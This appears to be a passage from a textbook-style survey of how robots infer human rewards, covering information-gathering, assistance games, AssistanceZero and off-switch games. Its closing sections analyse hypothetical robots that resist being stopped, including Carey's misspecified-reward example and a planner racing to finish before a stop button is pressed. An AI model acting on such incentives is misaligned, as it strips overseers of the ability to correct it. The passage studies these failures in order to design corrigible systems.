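Merker and colleagues also tried a version that set aside irrelevant features but kept what the demonstrations had implied about neglected ones. It did better than ordinary question selection but worse than the full method, so much of the full method's benefit came from discarding that misleading evidence. In their study with 12 people, naming the feature reduced perceived workload, but participants showed no clear overall preference for doing so.

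Neither study with people tested the diagnosis, because in both the researchers told the robot which feature the person had neglected. Diagnosis could be difficult in an ordinary kitchen. If the laptop always sits in the same far corner, the mug's distance from it will hardly vary whether or not the person is thinking about the laptop, so the robot will have little evidence of neglect until someone moves the laptop.

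## Acting while the reward is still uncertain

A robot holding a cup must act before it knows exactly what the person wants. It can plan for the most probable reward function, plan for the average reward under its beliefs, or add to that average the value of what it would learn from each action.

In the earlier mug example, the short path has a return of −4 − 2w and the detour has a return of −6. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to w = 3 and 0.7 to w = 0.5. It can also ask the person first and get a reliable answer.

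| How the robot plans | What it does | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| For the most probable reward | Takes the short path | −6.5 |
| For the average over its belief | Takes the detour | −6 |
| Counting the value of information | Asks, then takes the better path | −5.3, minus the cost of asking |

A robot that plans for the most probable reward ignores a 30 per cent chance that the person would hate the short path. Averaging over the possible rewards takes that chance into account, but assumes the robot will never learn which reward is right. Asking the person before a single carry is worthwhile if the question bothers them less than 0.7 seconds of extra carrying would. Before ten carries, that limit rises to 7 seconds.

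To value information exactly, the robot has to solve a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a planning problem where part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's reward parameters θ, and the solution must give an action for every belief the robot might reach. Computing this solution is rarely practical, so most robots plan with their current estimate and update it as they go, learning only what people happen to reveal.

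### A car that tests the driver

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, made a car seek information by adding a bonus to its reward. In Dragan's version of the formula, the car chooses:

U_R* = argmax R_R(x, U_R, U_H*(U_R; θ̂)) + λ [H(b) − E H(b′)], over the robot's plans

The first term is the return from the nested best-response method, computed with the current estimate θ̂ of the driver's parameters. In the second term, b is the current belief, b′ is the belief after the driver reacts, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The weight λ sets how much return the car will give up to learn about the driver.

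Suppose the car assigns equal probability to a driver being attentive or distracted, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the car stays in its own lane, both kinds of driver carry on, so the probabilities don't change. Suppose that when it edges towards the driver's lane, attentive drivers brake 90 per cent of the time and distracted ones 20 per cent. The probability that the driver is attentive then rises to 0.82 if the driver brakes and falls to 0.11 otherwise. On average, the move reduces the uncertainty by about 0.4 bits.

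Sadigh and colleagues learned a driver's reward from demonstrations, then lowered the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. In three simulated scenes, the robot car edged towards a driver's lane, braked in front of a driver, or inched into an intersection.

They compared this car with one that only watched, using the study of eight drivers described earlier. The probing car gave "attentive" a higher probability when drivers were watching the road and a lower one when they were playing with a phone. Averaged over both cars, the probability of "attentive" was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, so the estimates favored the correct driver type but were far from certain. The probing car also adjusted its behavior as it learned, backing up at the intersection to make space for distracted drivers. The later journal paper, *Planning for cars that coordinate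 with people*, reports that probing made the car more efficient.

Sadigh and colleagues chose by experiment how much weight to give learning relative to driving, and didn't test whether people accept being probed. They assumed that drivers stay the same throughout, though a cautious driver may turn aggressive when a car keeps nosing into their lane. They said exploring safely would be crucial. A robot arm holding hot coffee could explore safely by asking its question in words.

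### A game with one reward and one secret

The bonus treats information as valuable in itself, so a car with a large λ will test drivers even when the answer wouldn't change its plan. An *assistance game* needs no bonus. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a two-player game with these parts:

- the states, and the actions open to the person and the robot
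- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set of possible reward parameters θ
- a single reward r(x, u_R, u_H; θ), which both players receive
- starting probabilities for the state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor.

The person sees θ at the start, but the robot never does. At each step, both see the state, act, and see what the other did. The robot always aims to maximise the person's reward, not to copy the person's desires. For example, a robot that learns that someone wants coffee in the morning should bring them coffee rather than want coffee itself.

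Both players lose if the robot misunderstands, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot to learn. In one example from the paper, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot expects people to behave that way, it concludes that θ is below a half, averages over that range to get 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 1.00, a loss of 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 4.1.

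Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Someone working alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

When the robot makes its 90 or 50 items, it plans for the average θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is optimal once the robot can learn nothing more about θ. Planning for the average can be a mistake while the robot can still learn from the person.

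### Experts and teachers

The same thing happens with demonstrations. Dragan points out that a gymnastics coach doesn't demonstrate a move the way they would perform it at the Olympics. She writes the difference like this, where θ* is the person's true reward:

expert: U_H = argmax R_H(x, U_R, U_H; θ*)

teacher: U_H = argmax P(θ* | x, U_R, U_H)

An expert demonstrator maximises the return, while a teacher maximises the probability that the robot infers the right reward. In an assistance game, the human's best behaviour is usually a compromise between the two, because the reward earned during the demonstration also counts towards the return.

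Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a grid with several areas of high reward. The expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. The teacher visited two high-reward areas, and the robot's estimate of the rewards was much more accurate. Across 500 random reward functions, robots that learned from the teacher did better on every measure, including how much reward they later collected.

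Both demonstrators were programs, so the experiment doesn't show that people teach this way. The robot used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and interpreted every demonstration as an expert's, so good teaching helped even though the robot's inference didn't account for it.

A robot can also interpret an action as a deliberate hint. Researchers call this *pragmatic* interpretation, after pragmatics, the study of how listeners work out what a speaker means. If someone carrying a mug makes a wide curve around an empty chair, a robot that expects efficient behaviour may attribute the detour to clumsiness. A pragmatic robot would try to infer what the person wanted it to notice, perhaps that someone usually sits there.

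### How far the solvers have come

Assistance games are hard to solve because each player has to reason about how the other reasons. Finding the best pair of policies for two players with private information generally takes time that grows doubly exponentially. In an assistance game, only θ is private, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the problem into a POMDP for a single planner. The planner still has to choose a human action for every possible θ. With ten possible values of θ and five human actions, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 10 million, at every step.

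Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant to the game. Their method also works if the person isn't perfectly rational. It let them solve larger games, in which the simulated person taught, the robot interpreted the teaching, and the person ended up better off.

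Work before 2025 covered fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Its assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, but can't see the plan. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, barely helped. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Its results improved a little when the researchers rewarded it only for blocks it placed itself, but they warn that this could teach an assistant to keep the human from building.

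AssistanceZero predicts the goal and chooses actions in separate steps. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions, much as a chess program does. The table gives results with a simulated person on houses not in the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
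|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

Sixteen people built houses with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. If someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others like them.

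Human models that simply maximised reward, with or without noise, predicted real players poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from a model that combined imitation of real players with planning. This suggests that the noisy-choice formula is a poor model of people, at least in a task where they have thousands of possible actions.

AssistanceZero also computes a best response to a fixed model of the person, so it doesn't account for how people would change their behaviour to teach it. The penalty for a misplaced block is only one point, and the block can be removed, whereas a scald is more serious and can't be undone.

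Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, address the mutual reasoning directly, in repeated games where the person and the robot each make one move per round. With their algorithms, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They prove that, under a widely held assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction. The result allows preferences to change from round to round, but it requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm too, which few people will do.

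### A belief that cannot rise far enough

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a much easier game, in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one left. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order.

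Suppose the person wants shape A, and let b be the robot's starting probability for it. The person puts a block at the side. A robot that treats them as working alone reasons that someone building A would always do this, while someone building B would do it half the time. Its new belief in A is:

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

If b is 0.2, the new belief is 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33. B is still twice as likely as A, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have ruled out A and completed B from the other side, so the person can't get shape A whatever they do.

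This happens whenever b is below 1/3. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes the person never makes a mistake. The belief can't rise past a certain level because placing the block at the side is a perfectly good move for both shapes.

Lazarski and Fisac remove the ceiling with one round of best responses. They imagine a person who knows how this robot reasons and chooses the move that will get the best response from it. The imagined robot chooses noisily, with a rationality parameter of 1. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1. With b = 0.2, the robot puts its block at the side 34 per cent of the time after seeing a block at the side, and 88 per cent of the time after seeing one on top. The person can therefore expect these scores for the two blocks together:

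| Person wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Shape A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Shape B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants A should place the block at the side, and someone who wants B should place it on top. Both moves were equally good for B when the person worked alone, but now each move indicates one shape. The real robot assumes the person has reasoned this way, so after they place a block at the side, the robot is certain they want A and completes it, whatever it believed at the start.

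The imagined robot has to choose noisily. If it always chose its best option, it would complete B after either move, so both entries in each row would be equal and the moves would no longer convey any information. The certainty also depends on the person being perfectly rational. If the person chooses noisily between the scores in the table with a rationality parameter of 1, a block at the side raises the belief in A only to 0.31. With a parameter of 5, the belief reaches 0.71.

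Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round gives an optimal solution to the whole game if the game is *action-separable*, meaning that each goal has its own best signals, which no other goal shares, and that sending one doesn't reduce the person's reward. The block game qualifies because someone who wants B loses no reward by going on top first. The paperclip game doesn't qualify because teaching reduces the reward by 0.02. Their program checks whether a game qualifies and solves it in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

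The method was tested by calculation, without human participants, and a real person may not know the convention. If people who want B still choose at random between the two moves, the pragmatic robot will build A for half of them. With b = 0.2, it builds the wrong shape for 40 per cent of all people, while the robot that treats people as working alone is wrong only for the 20 per cent who want A.

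Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised this kind of concern, but reply that the pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result. In the block game, a person who learns the convention can get either shape from the pragmatic robot, but can't get shape A from the other robot however much they learn. This argument is strong for a robot someone uses every day but weaker for one they meet once.

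### Why an uncertain robot lets people stop it

Sometimes the most useful instruction a person can give a robot is to stop. A robot that is sure its plan is good has a reason to prevent this, because stopping would end the plan. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found in *The Off-Switch Game* that uncertainty about the reward can give the robot a reason to let the person stop it.

In their game, the robot can act without giving the person a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. The plan is worth U to the person, and being off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. Suppose the robot thinks a carry is worth 2 with probability 0.8 and −5 with probability 0.2:

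act: 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6

switch off: 0

wait, if the person always decides correctly: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6

Waiting is best because the person stops the robot exactly when carrying would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

People also make mistakes. The next table assumes that the person makes the wrong decision equally often for good and bad plans.

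| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Return from acting | Waiting is better if the person is wrong less than |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 38% of the time |
| 98% | 1.86 | 5% of the time |
| 100% | 2 | Never better |

For a belief shaped like a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives an exact formula:

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U. An override is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. Waiting becomes more attractive the less certain the robot is and the better the person is at telling good plans from bad ones. In the paper's example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, the purpose of the trip is clear and the passenger has poor judgement, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

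Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most valuable to the person when its uncertainty about the reward matches the evidence. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is too uncertain keeps proposing the wrong plans. The loss grows with the number of plans it can choose from.

Whether a robot has reason to let a person stop it also depends on what each of them can see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the robot and the person each see only part of the situation, the robot may have a reason to avoid being stopped, even by a perfectly rational person. For example, a robot arm that can see that a cup is empty might expect a person behind the arm, who can't see inside the cup, to stop it from carrying the cup for fear of a spill. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under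 which a robot in an assistance game will shut down when asked, including that the robot knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary stop.

### When the true reward is not on the list

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a robot can lose its reason to obey a stop if programmers make mistakes in the set of possible rewards. Suppose the mug is dripping on someone's sleeve, but the robot has no feature for drips. Under the rewards it considers, carrying the mug is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2, so acting is worth 1.5 on average. Waiting for a person who is wrong 10 per cent of the time is worth only 1.35. The robot therefore goes ahead, and if the person stops it, it can only conclude that they made a mistake.

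This is a serious objection, because the robot resists correction in exactly the cases where its designers have left something out. Bobu and colleagues proposed that when a push fits no reward, the robot should lower its estimate of the person's rationality. Here that would make the problem worse, because the less rational a person seems, the less reason the robot has to wait for their decision.

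A designer could reserve some probability for the plan causing harm that no feature captures. But the table suggests that a small amount won't be enough. If the designer reserves 2 per cent for a loss of 5, the robot waits only for people who are wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. The right amount is also hard to estimate, because it has to cover harms nobody has thought of.

Carey argues for robots that obey a stop command under weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly, rather than a whole set of rewards being right. For a robot arm, a stop button wired directly to the motors comes close to this. The robot can't ignore the button, but its planner could still learn to finish carrying an object before anyone can reach the button.

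*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) changes the objective instead, putting safety in separate rewards that take priority over the task. It proves that no single reward of the usual kind can guarantee acceptable shutdown behaviour in every environment of a broad class. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game. It proposes making preferences about shutdown independent of preferences about the task, so that the robot neither prevents nor causes a shutdown.

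Other proposals don't rely on uncertainty about the reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes one by Thornley, in which the robot has no preference between shorter and longer trajectories and so gains nothing by preventing shutdown. It also describes Christiano's suggestion to train systems by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown.

All these replies leave the designer to decide what a stop should do. The off-switch game assigns a value of 0 to being switched off, but an arm that halts abruptly while holding a full mug above someone's lap may spill it. A safer stop might slow the arm, keep the mug level and move it away from the person, which requires at least a rough idea of what the person wants.
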